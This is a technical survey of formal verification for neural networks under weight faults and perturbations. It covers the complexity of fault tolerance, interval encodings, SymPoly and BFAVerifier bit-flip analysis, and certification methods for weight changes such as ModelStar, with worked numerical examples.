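Digital memory stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a fault cannot make a weight irrational. A certificate for a breaking fault lists the flipped bits and the neurons whose ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Once the flips are applied, every weight is a known number, so a computer can check the certificate by solving one linear program. This works for any k, and also for shared weights. Deciding whether a breaking fault exists is therefore in NP, and k-fault tolerance is in co-NP.

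Checking tolerance is a co-NP problem, although Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that it is NP-complete. To show membership in NP, they guess an input and an attack vector, build the corrupted network and run it once. A successful guess shows that the network is *not* tolerant, so this argument places the search for a breaking fault in NP and tolerance, its complement, in co-NP. If tolerance were also NP-complete, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which would be a major result. A tolerant network may therefore have no short proof of its tolerance.

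The other half of their proof shows that proving tolerance is at least as hard as proving an ordinary property. It places several copies of an ordinary network side by side and requires at least one copy to give a correct output. If there are more copies than parameters that may change, at least one copy stays intact, so the combined network is tolerant exactly when the original network has its property. Zhang and colleagues use n + 1 copies, where n is the number of flips per parameter. The argument needs m + 1, where m is the number of parameters that may change, but this makes no difference for their default of m = 1. For ReLU networks, finding a bit flip that breaks the property is thus NP-complete and proving tolerance is co-NP-complete, the same as for changed inputs.

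If X is a single input and k is fixed, the problem is even in P, since a computer can try every fault and the number of faults is polynomial in the number of parameters. But the degree of that polynomial grows with k, so the problem is easy only in theory.

### Intervals for weights that the computation reads once

Wurm's construction needs a weight that is used in two places. In the version of 25 September 2026, Wurm lists as open the case where each weight has its own interval and is used by only one connection, which includes fully connected layers. The short argument below shows that the search for a breaking fault is in NP.

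Let y be the value entering a connection, w its weight, which may lie anywhere from l to u, and z = w × y the product. If y is not negative, z satisfies

l·y ≤ z ≤ u·y.

If y is negative, the bounds swap, so u·y ≤ z ≤ l·y. Both versions are linear in y and z because l and u are known numbers, and neither contains w.

This step neither loses nor adds solutions. Every permitted weight gives a z within the bounds, and every y and z that satisfy the bounds come from a permitted weight. If y is not zero, that weight is w = z/y, which lies between l and u. If y is zero, the bounds force z to be zero, and any permitted weight will do. We can recover each weight independently because it belongs to a single connection. An uncertain bias does not need this step because the network adds it instead of multiplying by it.

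The certificate therefore records whether the value of each neuron and input coordinate is negative, and whether each ReLU is active. The remaining constraints are linear, so a linear program can determine whether a breaking fault is consistent with the certificate. With a budget of k faults, the certificate also lists the k weights that may change, and the others keep their stored values. The search is in NP in both cases. For ReLU networks it is NP-complete, because known weights are the special case in which every interval has zero width, and proving tolerance is co-NP-complete. The answer to Wurm's question is therefore that the unshared case is not ∃ℝ-hard, unless NP = ∃ℝ.

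To test this on the small network, let both inputs range from 0.8 to 1.2. The first hidden neuron is then 0, and the second, h, lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A single bit flip can change the network's last weight, w, to values between −5/7 and 1, so the product z = wh must satisfy −5h/7 ≤ z ≤ h. The network's answer changes to class 2 if z is above 0. One solution is h = 0.8 and z = 0.8, which gives w = z/h = 1, the value of the weight after its sign bit flips.

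The same encoding had appeared years earlier in work with a different aim. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) merged neurons to make large networks easier to verify. A merged neuron stands for several original ones, so its connections carry intervals of weights. If two neurons with outgoing weights of 7, 10, 8 and 11 merge, the new connection gets the interval from 14 to 22, which is the range from 7 to 11 multiplied by two, the number of merged neurons. Treating such a weight as a variable would make the constraints nonlinear, so they replaced it with the two ends of its interval. They needed only one pair of inequalities per neuron, because bounding the whole weighted sum is enough. These inequalities are correct only when the values entering a layer are not negative. That is always true after a ReLU, but the network's own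 inputs may be negative.

*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that draw their weights at random from a distribution. It looks for a range around each weight's mean within which every draw is safe. To handle negative inputs, it splits each input into a positive and a negative part. Theorem 1 states that all networks with weights in these ranges are safe if and only if the paper's system of constraints has no solution. The proof relies on the fact that the weighted sum changes continuously as the weights move from one end of their ranges to the other, so it passes through every value in between.

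Lechner and colleagues used a network to keep a simulated pendulum upright. With uncertain weights from the second layer onward, they proved that the pendulum never falls if every weight stays within 2 standard deviations of its mean. With uncertain weights in all layers, they proved this for 1.5 standard deviations, and the computation took 877 seconds instead of 40. The unknown signs of the inputs may explain part of the increase. These are small control problems, but a standard MILP solver handled them with all the weights concerned uncertain at the same time.

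### What sharing changes

When several connections use the same weight, the encoding remains sound but is no longer complete. Suppose a weight between 1 and 2 multiplies two pixels that both equal 1, so the two products are always equal. The encoding gives each product its own variable between 1 and 2, which allows one to be 1 while the other is 2. If the constraints still have no solution, the network is tolerant, but a solution may describe a fault that no single stored value can cause. Ruling out such solutions requires the equation z₁ × y₂ = z₂ × y₁, where z₁ and z₂ are the products for pixels y₁ and y₂. When the pixels are not known in advance, this equation reintroduces products of unknowns.

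The number of uncertain shared weights also matters. It grows with the size of the network in Wurm's construction. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when exactly one weight is uncertain, and remarks that every neuron's value is then linear in that weight, up to a constant. This holds for identity neurons if the weight occurs in only one layer, but not for the chain that computes w².

For any fixed number k of uncertain weights, even shared ones, the search for a breaking fault is in NP. If the input region is bounded, a certificate can list the k weights and the ReLUs that pass their values on. For given values of the k weights, the inputs and neuron values that satisfy all the constraints form a shape with flat sides, and the certificate also lists the constraints that meet at one of its corners. The standard formula for solving linear equations then expresses every neuron's value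 at this corner as a ratio of two polynomials in the k weights. This leaves a system of polynomial inequalities in k unknowns, which known algorithms can solve in polynomial time for fixed k. For ReLU networks the problem is also NP-hard, even with k = 1, because the uncertain weight may be one that no output depends on. ∃ℝ-hardness thus requires many uncertain shared weights at once.

### Which warnings about MILP survive

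Most complete verifiers turn a network into a MILP or search through the on/off states of its neurons. Wurm warns that adding the uncertain weights as further variables fails because they are multiplied by other variables. Wurm also concludes from the theorem that no reformulation can yield an exact MILP of polynomial size unless NP equals ∃ℝ.

The warning against simply adding the weights as variables applies to every fault model in which both factors vary. The stronger warning, that no reformulation helps, depends on the fault model:

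| What may change | Finding a breaking fault (ReLU networks) | Exact MILP of polynomial size |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bits, in shared or unshared weights | NP-complete | yes |
| Intervals, each weight used by one connection | NP-complete | yes |
| Intervals, a fixed number of shared weights | NP-complete | yes in principle, by a roundabout translation |
| Intervals, any number of shared weights | ∃ℝ-complete | only if NP = ∃ℝ |

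When stored bits are corrupted, binary variables can select the corrupted value. Linear constraints can exactly express the product of a binary variable and a bounded number, and BFAVerifier uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) of this general kind.

Wurm says that analog chips, in which every weight is slightly off, are exactly the setting of the theorem, and concludes that today's complete verifiers cannot handle them. This is too pessimistic for a fully connected layer with one device per connection, because the two-inequality encoding covers all the weights at once. Wurm's conclusion may well hold if a single device supplies a weight to many positions of a convolution. However, the networks in Wurm's proof mix exact and uncertain weights in a particular pattern, and the theorem does not settle whether ordinary convolutional networks are equally hard.

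Where the warning does hold, Wurm recommends polynomial optimisation methods and interval arithmetic that repeatedly splits the weight intervals. A verifier could also ignore the sharing, use the linear encoding and accept that some answers will be "unknown".

### Repair asks for one change that works on every input

Some questions about changed weights look similar but combine "some" and "every" differently. An attacker needs *some* fault that works on *some* input, while tolerance must hold for *every* fault and *every* input. Repairing a faulty network by changing at most k parameters requires *some* change that works for *every* input.

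Suppose a flip has set the last weight of the small network to 1, and we want to restore class 1 for all inputs between 0.8 and 1.2 by changing one other parameter. The second output is now h, while the first is still 0. Lowering the second output's bias to −8 steps, or −1.143, restores class 1 on the input (1, 1), where the second output becomes −0.143. But at (1.2, 1.2), h is 1.2 and the second output is 0.057, so the network still gives the wrong class. Raising the first output's weight on the second hidden neuron to 7 steps works for the whole region, because both outputs then equal h and ties go to class 1.

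One run of the network can confirm that a fault breaks it, but confirming a proposed repair requires verifying the network over the full input region, which is itself a co-NP problem. If the changed parameters can take only finitely many values, Wurm places repair in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and co-NP and is probably larger than either. If the parameters can take any real value in their intervals, the upper bound is ∃∀ℝ, the corresponding class above ∃ℝ. Wurm conjectures that repair is complete for these classes but has not proved it. Existing repair tools often search over real numbers and round the result afterwards, so they solve the real-valued problem but report the result as an answer to the finite one.

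The same order of "some" and "every" applies when an attacker wants some single fault that spoils every input in a region. Proving that no such fault exists gives a weaker guarantee than tolerance, because a fault could still spoil some of the inputs, but the proof is probably harder in the worst case.

### Random noise on the weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether hard verification problems depend on finely tuned weights and would therefore become easy with a little random noise. An adversary chooses a network with parameters between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) then changes every weight and bias independently. The verifier receives the noisy network and has to answer the ordinary question about its inputs.

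Soltanalian proved that no sound and complete verifier can do this in polynomial time on average for every original network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden neuron has at most three inputs.

The proof builds networks from logical formulas. A formula consists of m clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three simple statements is true. The network uses four ReLU neurons per clause, and its largest possible output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses must be false. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of at least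 m/60 on either side. The noise changes every parameter, but the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem.

In Soltanalian's setting, noise changes the weights before verification starts, so the verifier knows their values, unlike in a proof of tolerance. Each weight is therefore a constant multiplying an activation, and checking the property remains in co-NP. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

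## Bounding the output when one weight is known only to an interval

Before running the slower exact search, BFAVerifier tests one parameter at a time with bound propagation. Each test replaces the parameter with a symbol that can take any value in an interval containing the results of all permitted flips. If the correct output stays larger than the others throughout the interval and the input region, the parameter is safe.

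DeepPoly needs known weights, so Zhang and colleagues extended it to SymPoly, an abstract domain for networks with symbolic parameters. An abstract domain is a format for describing the values a neuron may take, together with a rule for each operation in the network. SymPoly keeps DeepPoly's format of two linear expressions and an interval per neuron, and adds rules only where a symbolic parameter enters the computation.

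### Multiply first, then relax

The neuron that illustrated DeepPoly earlier has a sum z between −0.5 and 1.5 and a value h = ReLU(z), which DeepPoly encloses between two lines:

z ≤ h ≤ 0.75z + 0.375.

Suppose one connection leaving this neuron has a suspect weight w, anywhere from 1 to 2. The verifier must bound the product p = w × h.

Plain intervals give 0 ≤ p ≤ 3 but don't capture how p depends on z. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), which covers networks with random weights, bounds such products with either intervals or linear functions.

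The obvious way to get linear bounds is to take DeepPoly's two lines for h and scale them by the weight. At z = −0.5 the true h is 0, but the lines allow anything from −0.5 to 0, and a weight of 2 stretches this to −1. The highest straight line that stays below all the scaled values is 1.25z − 0.375. The upper line simply doubles, so

1.25z − 0.375 ≤ p ≤ 1.5z + 0.75.

SymPoly reverses the order. A ReLU never gives a negative value, so the smallest weight always gives the smallest product and the largest weight the largest: h ≤ p ≤ 2h. Only then does SymPoly replace h with its lines, which gives

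z ≤ p ≤ 1.5z + 0.75.

The upper line is the same, but the lower line is 0.5 higher at z = −0.5 and meets the old lower line at z = 1.5, so the area between the upper and lower lines shrinks from 2.5 to 2.

That can decide whether a proof succeeds. Let the first output be p + g, where g = 1.5 − z is a second hidden neuron that is never negative in this region, and let the second output always be 1.2. SymPoly's lower line gives p + g ≥ z + 1.5 − z = 1.5, so the first output exceeds the second by at least 0.3. This bound is exact, since the true minimum is 1.5. The scaled lines give only 0.25z + 1.125, which falls to 1 at z = −0.5. That is below 1.2, so the verifier returns "unknown". Plain intervals give a lower bound of 0.

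Zhang and colleagues count the linear bounds in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) as an example of the scaling approach. Those bounds are used for a different purpose, to find boxes of weights in which every network is safe. They are linear in both the weights and the input, and all the weights may vary together. A direct comparison of the two tools would therefore mean little.

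### The rules for each sign of the weight

Write w_l and w_u for the ends of the weight's interval. Which of DeepPoly's two lines SymPoly uses depends on their signs:

| Weight interval | Lower bound on w × h | Upper bound on w × h | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| never negative | w_l × lower line | w_u × upper line | 1 to 2: from z to 1.5z + 0.75 |
| never positive | w_l × upper line | w_u × lower line | −2 to −1: from −1.5z − 0.75 to −z |
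| mixed | w_l × upper line | w_u × upper line | −1 to 2: from −0.75z − 0.375 to 1.5z + 0.75 |

If the interval contains only negative weights, the product is lowest when h is large and the weight is w_l, so the lower bound needs the upper line. If the interval contains both negative and positive weights, the product's minimum and maximum both occur at the largest h, so neither bound uses the lower line. If the neuron is always active, both lines equal z and the product lies between w_l·z and w_u·z. If it is always inactive, the product is 0 for any weight.

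SymPoly builds this into DeepPoly by adding a neuron that holds p. It connects this neuron to the next layer with weight 1 and sets the original connection's weight to 0. Backward substitution then works unchanged, and one SymPoly run takes almost exactly as long as one DeepPoly run.

Zhang and colleagues also give rules for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. Sigmoid is always positive, so the smallest weight again gives the smallest product. Tanh is negative for negative sums, so the smallest weight then gives the largest product, and the rules need separate cases for the sign of the sum.

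### Weights on the inputs, and biases

A weight in the first layer multiplies an input x directly, with no ReLU in between to guarantee a sign. If x is never negative, as with the brightness of a pixel, the product lies between w_l·x and w_u·x. If x is never positive, the two bounds change places. If x runs from a negative x_l to a positive x_u, the bounds are

lower: (w_l·x_u − w_u·x_l)/(x_u − x_l) · x − η

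upper: (w_u·x_u − w_l·x_l)/(x_u − x_l) · x + η

with η = −x_l·x_u·(w_u − w_l)/(x_u − x_l), which is positive.

For a weight from 1 to 2 and an input from −0.5 to 1.5, they become

1.25x − 0.375 ≤ w·x ≤ 1.75x + 0.375.

The lower line matches the one the scaling approach produced for the hidden neuron because, in both cases, the factor multiplying the weight may be negative. On a graph against x, the possible products fill two triangles that touch at x = 0, and the bounds are the top and bottom edges of the quadrilateral around them. At x = 0 the product can only be 0, but the bounds allow any value between −0.375 and 0.375. No pair of straight lines gives tighter bounds over the whole range.

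Implementations should use the formulas in the main text of the paper, because Zhang and colleagues swap the two slopes in the appendix. With the slopes swapped, the lower line in the example would reach 2.25 at x = 1.5, where a weight of 1 gives a product of only 1.5, so the verifier could report false proofs.

For a bias, SymPoly puts w_l into the neuron's lower expression and w_u into its upper one. This step loses no precision.

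### From flipped bits to intervals

The interval for a parameter has to contain every value that flipping up to n of its bits can produce. Flipping one bit of the 8-bit weight 85 (01010101 in binary) gives 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93, 117 or, if the sign bit flips, −43. A single interval containing all of these values would run from −43 to 117.

BFAVerifier uses two intervals instead, one without negative values and one without positive values, and runs SymPoly on each. It can read their ends off the bits. For a positive weight, clearing the n highest ones gives the lowest non-negative value, and setting the n highest zeros below the sign bit gives the highest. For the negative interval, it flips the sign bit and has n − 1 flips left for the other bits. For the weight 85 this gives:

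| Flips allowed | Non-negative interval | Negative interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 to 117 | −43 only |
| 2 | 5 to 125 | −107 to −11 |
| 4 | 0 to 127 | −127 to −1 |

With one flip, the split removes the 63 integers from −42 to 20, none of which can occur. With four flips, it removes no integers but still helps, mostly in the layer after the fault.

In the running example with a weight between −1 and 2, the mixed-sign rule puts p between −1.5 and 3. If the next neuron receives only p, its ReLU could be active or inactive, so the verifier has to relax it. The verifier can avoid this by splitting the weight's interval at 0 and running once on each part. p is never positive when the weight is between −1 and 0, and never negative when it is between 0 and 2, so the ReLU needs no relaxation in either run. If the next neuron also adds up other values, the split may not settle the ReLU's state, but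 it still narrows the range of its input.

When the input can be negative or positive, splitting the weight's interval at zero also tightens the bounds on the product itself. For a weight between −1 and 2 and an input x between −0.5 and 1.5, the bounding lines at x = 0 allow products from −1.125 to 1.125. After the split, they allow ±0.375 for the negative weights and ±0.75 for the positive ones.

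If SymPoly cannot prove the property for one of the two intervals, it cuts that interval at its midpoint, shrinks each half to the values that can occur, and tries again. Zhang and colleagues call this a binary search. Cutting the interval from 21 to 117 at its midpoint, 69, leaves 21 and 69 in the lower half and the values from 81 to 117 in the upper half. If the proof fails for the lower half too, the next cut separates 21 and 69 into single values. The search stops when SymPoly has proved the property for every piece or when the proof fails for a single value.

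For an interval with m possible values, halving takes at most 2m − 1 runs, which is less than twice the m runs needed to check each value separately. It reaches that maximum only if the proof fails on every piece that contains more than one value. Usually the first or second attempt succeeds.

### Where the bounds lose precision

Even after the split, most values in an interval cannot occur. The range from 21 to 117 contains 97 integers, but a single flip of 85 produces only seven of them, plus 85 itself if nothing flips. A proof for the interval has to cover the other 89 as well. Repeatedly halving the interval removes these impossible values, so they add computing time but do not ultimately prevent a proof.

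The extra neuron for p causes another loss. The original neuron h usually feeds other neurons in the next layer too, and SymPoly bounds p and h separately although they rise and fall together. In the earlier DeepPoly example, the outputs were A = h and B = 0.8h − 0.2, and A led by at least 0.2. Let the weight into A now vary from 1 to 2, so that A = p. The lead can only grow. But SymPoly has to bound p − 0.8h + 0.2, and it uses the lower line for p and the upper line for h:

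z − 0.8 × (0.75z + 0.375) + 0.2 = 0.4z − 0.1.

At z = −0.5 this is −0.3, so the proof fails. Using the inequality p ≥ h, which also holds here, would have kept the two terms together and guaranteed a lead of 0.1. Once halving has reduced the weight's interval to a single number, the verifier can merge the terms as usual.

Convolutions make this kind of loss much worse. Zhang and colleagues rewrite a convolution as an ordinary layer in which the suspect weight appears several times. In their example, a 2 × 2 grid slides over a 3 × 3 image and uses each of its weights at four positions. SymPoly bounds the product at each position separately, so its bounds, like the linear encoding of shared weights, allow the copies to take different values. Zhang and colleagues expect a significant loss of precision on convolutional networks, and they tested only fully connected ones. Halving the interval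 would help here too, since all the copies are known once the weight is a single number. But the more often the tool has to halve down to single values, the less it saves over checking each flip.

Relaxing ReLUs over an input region loosens the output bounds even when the weight is known exactly. According to Zhang and colleagues, SymPoly's linear bounds are the best possible for a method that fixes two per neuron in advance, and they doubt that a tighter relaxation of the weighted ReLU would gain much. They see more promise in branch-and-bound methods, which treat a ReLU's active and inactive states as separate cases, and in linear lower bounds that the verifier adjusts during the proof.

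### Comparison with checking each flip separately

To measure the advantages and drawbacks of using intervals, Zhang and colleagues compared SymPoly with the direct method, which runs DeepPoly once for every possible flipped value. They used 28 quantised networks that classify handwritten digits, half with 4-bit and half with 8-bit parameters. Each network has three or five hidden layers of 10 to 1,024 neurons, and the largest has about 6 million parameters. They tested each network on 20 images, with three input regions per image, of radius 0 (the image alone), 2 and 4, presumably in grey levels out of 255. They allowed up to 1, 2 or 4 flipped bits in one parameter. Checking every parameter of the large networks would have taken too long, so they drew 100 weights and up to 100 biases at random from each layer.

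The table gives the share of these parameters that each method proved safe.

| Bits | Radius | Flips allowed | Each flip separately | SymPoly with halving | SymPoly without halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 98.55% | 98.55% | 98.51% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 95.94% | 95.96% | 95.72% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 95.06% | 95.14% | 94.55% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 99.03% | 99.03% | 99.02% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 96.19% | 96.22% | 95.99% |
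| 8 | 4 | 4 | 95.11% | 95.22% | 94.59% |

With halving, the share of parameters that only the direct method could prove safe was 0.00% in all 18 settings. Without halving, SymPoly missed at most 0.59% of the parameters. The gaps inside the intervals therefore matter little on these networks, even when four bits may flip and the two intervals together cover nearly the whole range of the format.

More surprisingly, SymPoly proved up to 0.11% of parameters safe that the direct method could not, even though a wider interval should make a proof harder. Zhang and colleagues explain that the interval changes the bounds on later neurons, occasionally for the better. One possible cause is DeepPoly's choice between the lower lines h ≥ z and h ≥ 0. DeepPoly picks the line that leaves the smaller area, which is not always the better one for proving the property, and a slightly different range can change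 which line it picks.

The saving in time is far larger than any difference in precision:

| Bits | Each flip separately | SymPoly with halving | SymPoly without halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.9 GPU hours | 14.2 GPU hours | 13.6 GPU hours |
| 8 | 488.2 GPU hours | 14.8 GPU hours | 14.0 GPU hours |

The number of runs explains these figures. An 8-bit parameter has 8 possible values after one flip, 36 after up to two and 162 after up to four, so the direct method needs 206 runs over the three settings. SymPoly without halving needs two runs per setting, or six in all. The ratio is about 34, close to the measured time ratio of 35. For 4-bit parameters, the direct method needs 4 + 10 + 15 = 29 runs, so the expected ratio is about 5, again close to the measured one. Halving added only about 5% to the time, so most intervals must have passed on the first attempt.

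The saving applies to the flips within one parameter. The tool still has to treat every parameter separately, so a network with 4 million parameters needs about 8 million runs for each input region.

### What "unknown" means

When BFAVerifier reports "unknown" for a parameter, it has found a specific value that a permitted flip can produce and for which bound propagation could not prove the property. This value may actually violate the property, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it holds.

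When the verifier cannot prove a single image safe, the cause should nearly always be a real fault. With one input and one known weight, every neuron has a single known value, so the verifier has nothing to relax. A proof that should succeed can then fail only because two outputs tie or because of the small safety margin that the tool adds for rounding errors in its own arithmetic. The exact search supports this. On six small 8-bit networks with single images and one flip, it found a breaking fault in 69 of the 73 cases that SymPoly had left open. About 1% of the sampled 8-bit parameters therefore had a single bit whose flip changes the classification of a given image.

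For single bit flips in 8-bit networks, the share of "unknown" parameters rises from 0.97% at radius 0 to 1.59% at radius 2 and 3.78% at radius 4. A larger region contains more inputs on which a fault could cause an error, but it also loosens the bounds, and the percentages do not show how much of the rise comes from each effect.

A single "unknown" parameter leaves the whole network unproved, so 99% of parameters being safe does not mean that 99% of networks are. But SymPoly is sound, so every parameter with a breaking flip is among the "unknown" ones. The exact search therefore only has to check those, which are usually a few per cent of the parameters or fewer.

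## Certifying small changes to a whole layer of weights

SymPoly handles a large change to one weight, whereas rounding and drift in analog devices slightly change every weight in a layer. A certificate against such changes is a proof that the network still classifies a given input correctly when each weight in a layer changes by at most ε. The largest ε for which a method can give this proof is the certified radius.

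### Linear bounds in the weights

In 2020, *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* adapted bound propagation from uncertain inputs to uncertain weights. The input is a single image and only one layer's weights are uncertain, so the values entering that layer are known, and each neuron's sum can change by at most ε times the sum of their absolute values. After that layer, the method encloses each ReLU between two lines and works backwards from the outputs to find a lower and an upper bound on each one, much as DeepPoly does. As ε grows, the lower bound for the correct class falls and the upper bounds for the other classes rise, so a bisection search can find the largest ε at which the correct class's lower bound is still above the others' upper bounds.

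The method can certify a much smaller radius than the true one, as a neuron with two uncertain weights shows. Both its inputs are 1 and both its weights are 0.25, so its sum z and its value h are 0.5. As in the earlier DeepPoly example, it feeds two outputs, A = h and B = 0.8h − 0.2, and A has to be larger. A exceeds B by 0.2h + 0.2, which is at least 0.2 whatever the two weights are, so the true radius is unlimited. But the method bounds A and B separately. A is at least 0.5 − 2ε and B is at most 0.2 + 1.6ε, and these bounds meet at ε = 1/12, so the certified radius is only about 0.083. It is this small because the method allows h to be low in A and high in B at the same time.

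The bounds loosen with every layer between the changed weights and the output. The table shows certified radii for the last four layers of a ten-layer classifier of handwritten digits, next to the largest weight change that the fault sneaking attack made in each layer. This attack makes the network misclassify chosen images and is meant to leave its other answers intact.

| Changed layer | Certified radius | Largest change made by the attack |
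|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

Both columns rank the layers in the same order, but in layer 7 the attack's change is 21,000 times the certified radius. The attack does not search for the smallest harmful change, so the true radius may be much smaller than the attack's change. But from layer 7 to layer 10, the attack's change grows by less than a factor of two while the certified radius grows by a factor of about 4,000, so most of the growth in the certified radius probably comes from the bounds getting tighter.

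When the weights of two layers are uncertain, the method falls back on plain intervals after the second. The paper also used its radii to guide quantisation, keeping each rounded weight within the certified radius of its original value. This raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer house-number classifier by around 10%.

### A bound on the lead between two classes

Tsai and colleagues bounded the lead of one class over another directly. Suppose the weights of layer N change by up to ε in a network with L layers. The lead of class i over class j then shrinks by at most

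ε × ‖z‖₁ × R_(N+1) × … × R_(L−1) × ‖w_i − w_j‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, z is the list of values entering layer N, and w_i and w_j are the weights of the two outputs. R_m is the largest row sum of layer m, where a neuron's row sum is the total of the absolute values of its incoming weights. The first two factors limit how far any neuron's sum in layer N can move. Each R_m limits how much layer m can amplify that movement, and the last factor limits its effect on the lead. If the output layer itself changes, the exact limit of 2ε‖z‖₁ given earlier applies.

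In the two-weight example, ‖z‖₁ is 2 and the outputs' weights differ by 0.2, so the lead shrinks by at most 0.4ε. The lead starts at 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.75, nine times that of the 2020 method. The formula gives a larger radius here because it uses the difference between the two outputs' weights.

This advantage disappears in deep networks. The factor R_m is calculated as if every neuron in a layer moved by the maximum amount and all the movements added up. It also includes neurons that the ReLU has switched off. If a neuron has 256 incoming weights with an average size of 0.05, its row sum is 12.8, so each further layer could make the bound about 13 times looser.

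Tsai and colleagues extended the formula to several changed layers by adding up one such term per layer. The printed terms use column sums instead of row sums, which can make the bound too small, so an implementation should keep the row sums. The formula takes little enough computation to use in training, and Tsai and colleagues added it to the training loss of a small digit classifier, together with a penalty on large weights. When they attacked the weights with increasingly large changes, the area under the accuracy curve was about twice that of an ordinarily trained network.

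### Star sets

ModelStar, which Zubair and colleagues published in April 2026, describes the possible values of a layer by a star set. A star set consists of all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,

where c is a fixed centre, the v_j are fixed directions, and the α_j are unknown numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Each pair of a direction and its unknown is called a generator. A layer with known weights W and biases b turns a star set into another star set exactly: the centre becomes Wc + b, each direction v_j becomes Wv_j, and the constraints stay the same.

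Uncertain weights enter the star set as generators. If the input x is known and each unknown α_j shifts the weights by α_j M_j and the biases by α_j m_j, the layer's sums are

(Wx + b) + α₁(M₁x + m₁) + α₂(M₂x + m₂) + …

This is a star set with centre Wx + b and one generator per unknown. It is exact because the α_j multiply only known numbers. In the two-weight example with ε = 0.5, the neuron's sum is z = 0.5 + α₁ + α₂, where α₁ and α₂ each lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

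The approximation starts at the next ReLU. Here z lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron may be active or inactive. ModelStar's approximate mode introduces a new unknown for h and keeps three constraints on it: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.75z + 0.375. DeepPoly would keep only one of the two lower bounds. At the output, a linear program checks whether the star set contains a point where B is at least as large as A. A's smallest possible lead over B is 0.2, which matches the true minimum, so the proof succeeds. It would succeed for any ε, since h ≥ 0 alone is enough. In larger networks, the three constraints still allow some values that the ReLU cannot produce, and ModelStar returns "unknown" if the final set intersects the unsafe region.

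One generator per weight is too many for large layers. The first layer of the digit classifier in the experiments has 802,816 weights but only 1,024 neurons. Each weight in a fully connected layer affects only one neuron's sum, so if the weights move independently, all of a neuron's generators can be merged into one without losing precision. This reduces the layer's generators to 1,024.

After this merger, the star set is a box in which each neuron's sum has its own interval. The 2020 method starts from the same box, so for independent changes in a fully connected layer, ModelStar's better results must come from how it treats the later layers and compares the outputs. An ordinary verifier for uncertain inputs could also start from this box, with the neurons' sums as its inputs. Zubair and colleagues compared ModelStar only with the two older methods for weights, so it is unknown how it would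 perform against the best input verifiers on the same task.

### Convolutions

In a convolution, the generators keep information that a box would lose. Suppose two weights, both 0.5, slide over three pixels with values 1, 2 and 1. Each weight may move by 0.1. The sums at the two positions are

s₁ = 1.5 + α₁ + 2α₂ and s₂ = 1.5 + 2α₁ + α₂.

Each sum lies between 1.2 and 1.8. Because both positions use the same two weights, the difference s₁ − s₂ equals α₂ − α₁, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If s₁ + 0.4 must exceed s₂, the star set proves it with a margin of 0.2. A box treats the sums as independent, so it allows s₁ = 1.2 together with s₂ = 1.8, and the proof fails.

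ModelStar can save memory by replacing the star set with this box. The replacement is sound and reduces the number of generators from one per weight to at most one per neuron. Zubair and colleagues used it for convolutional layers with more weights than neurons. In a network with five convolutional layers, they kept the exact set for the first two and used the box for the other three. ModelStar proved all 20 test images safe when the first layer's weights moved by up to 0.5% of the layer's range (its largest weight minus its smallest). The figure was 0.2% for the second layer, and about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03% for the third, fourth and fifth. Zubair and colleagues attribute the lower figures for the last three layers mainly to the box, although these layers also have many more weights (4,608, 18,432 and 73,728, compared with 72 and 1,152 for the first two).

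The exact sets require a lot of computation. Changes to the second layer took longer to verify than changes to the first, even though fewer ReLU layers follow the second, because its star set has 1,152 generators instead of 72.

### Several uncertain layers

If an earlier layer is already uncertain, the unknowns of the two layers multiply. Let the sum s₁ from the convolution feed an output through a weight 1 + β, with β between −0.1 and 0.1. The output is

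(1 + β)s₁ = 1.5 + α₁ + 2α₂ + 1.5β + βα₁ + 2βα₂.

The last two terms are not linear. ModelStar replaces them with one new unknown between −0.03 and 0.03, without tracking how it depends on α₁, α₂ and β. This gives a lower bound of 1.02 on the output, which is below the true minimum of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. In general, if m generators enter a layer with n neurons and q uncertain parameters, ModelStar's set for that layer has up to m + n + q generators.

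Much of this loss looks avoidable. The encoding that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal used for merged neurons puts the output between 0.9s₁ and 1.1s₁, which gives the exact minimum of 1.08. In a fully connected layer that follows a ReLU, the encoding needs only one new unknown per neuron. Star sets accept any linear constraints, so ModelStar could use this encoding without adding more generators than it does now.

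### What the experiments proved

Zubair and colleagues tested five networks. In all their experiments, the input is a single point, and every weight of the affected layer can move independently by the same percentage of the layer's range. They call the 2020 method Certificated-Robust and Tsai and colleagues' formula Formal-Robust. The code for Certificated-Robust was no longer available, so they reimplemented the method from its paper.

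The main comparison uses a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons. When all weights of the first layer could move by 0.03% of their range, ModelStar proved 189 of 200 images safe and Certificated-Robust 52. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, a tutorial for the tool, gives results for the later layers on 100 images:

| Changed layer | Change allowed (% of range) | ModelStar | Certificated-Robust | Formal-Robust |
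|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
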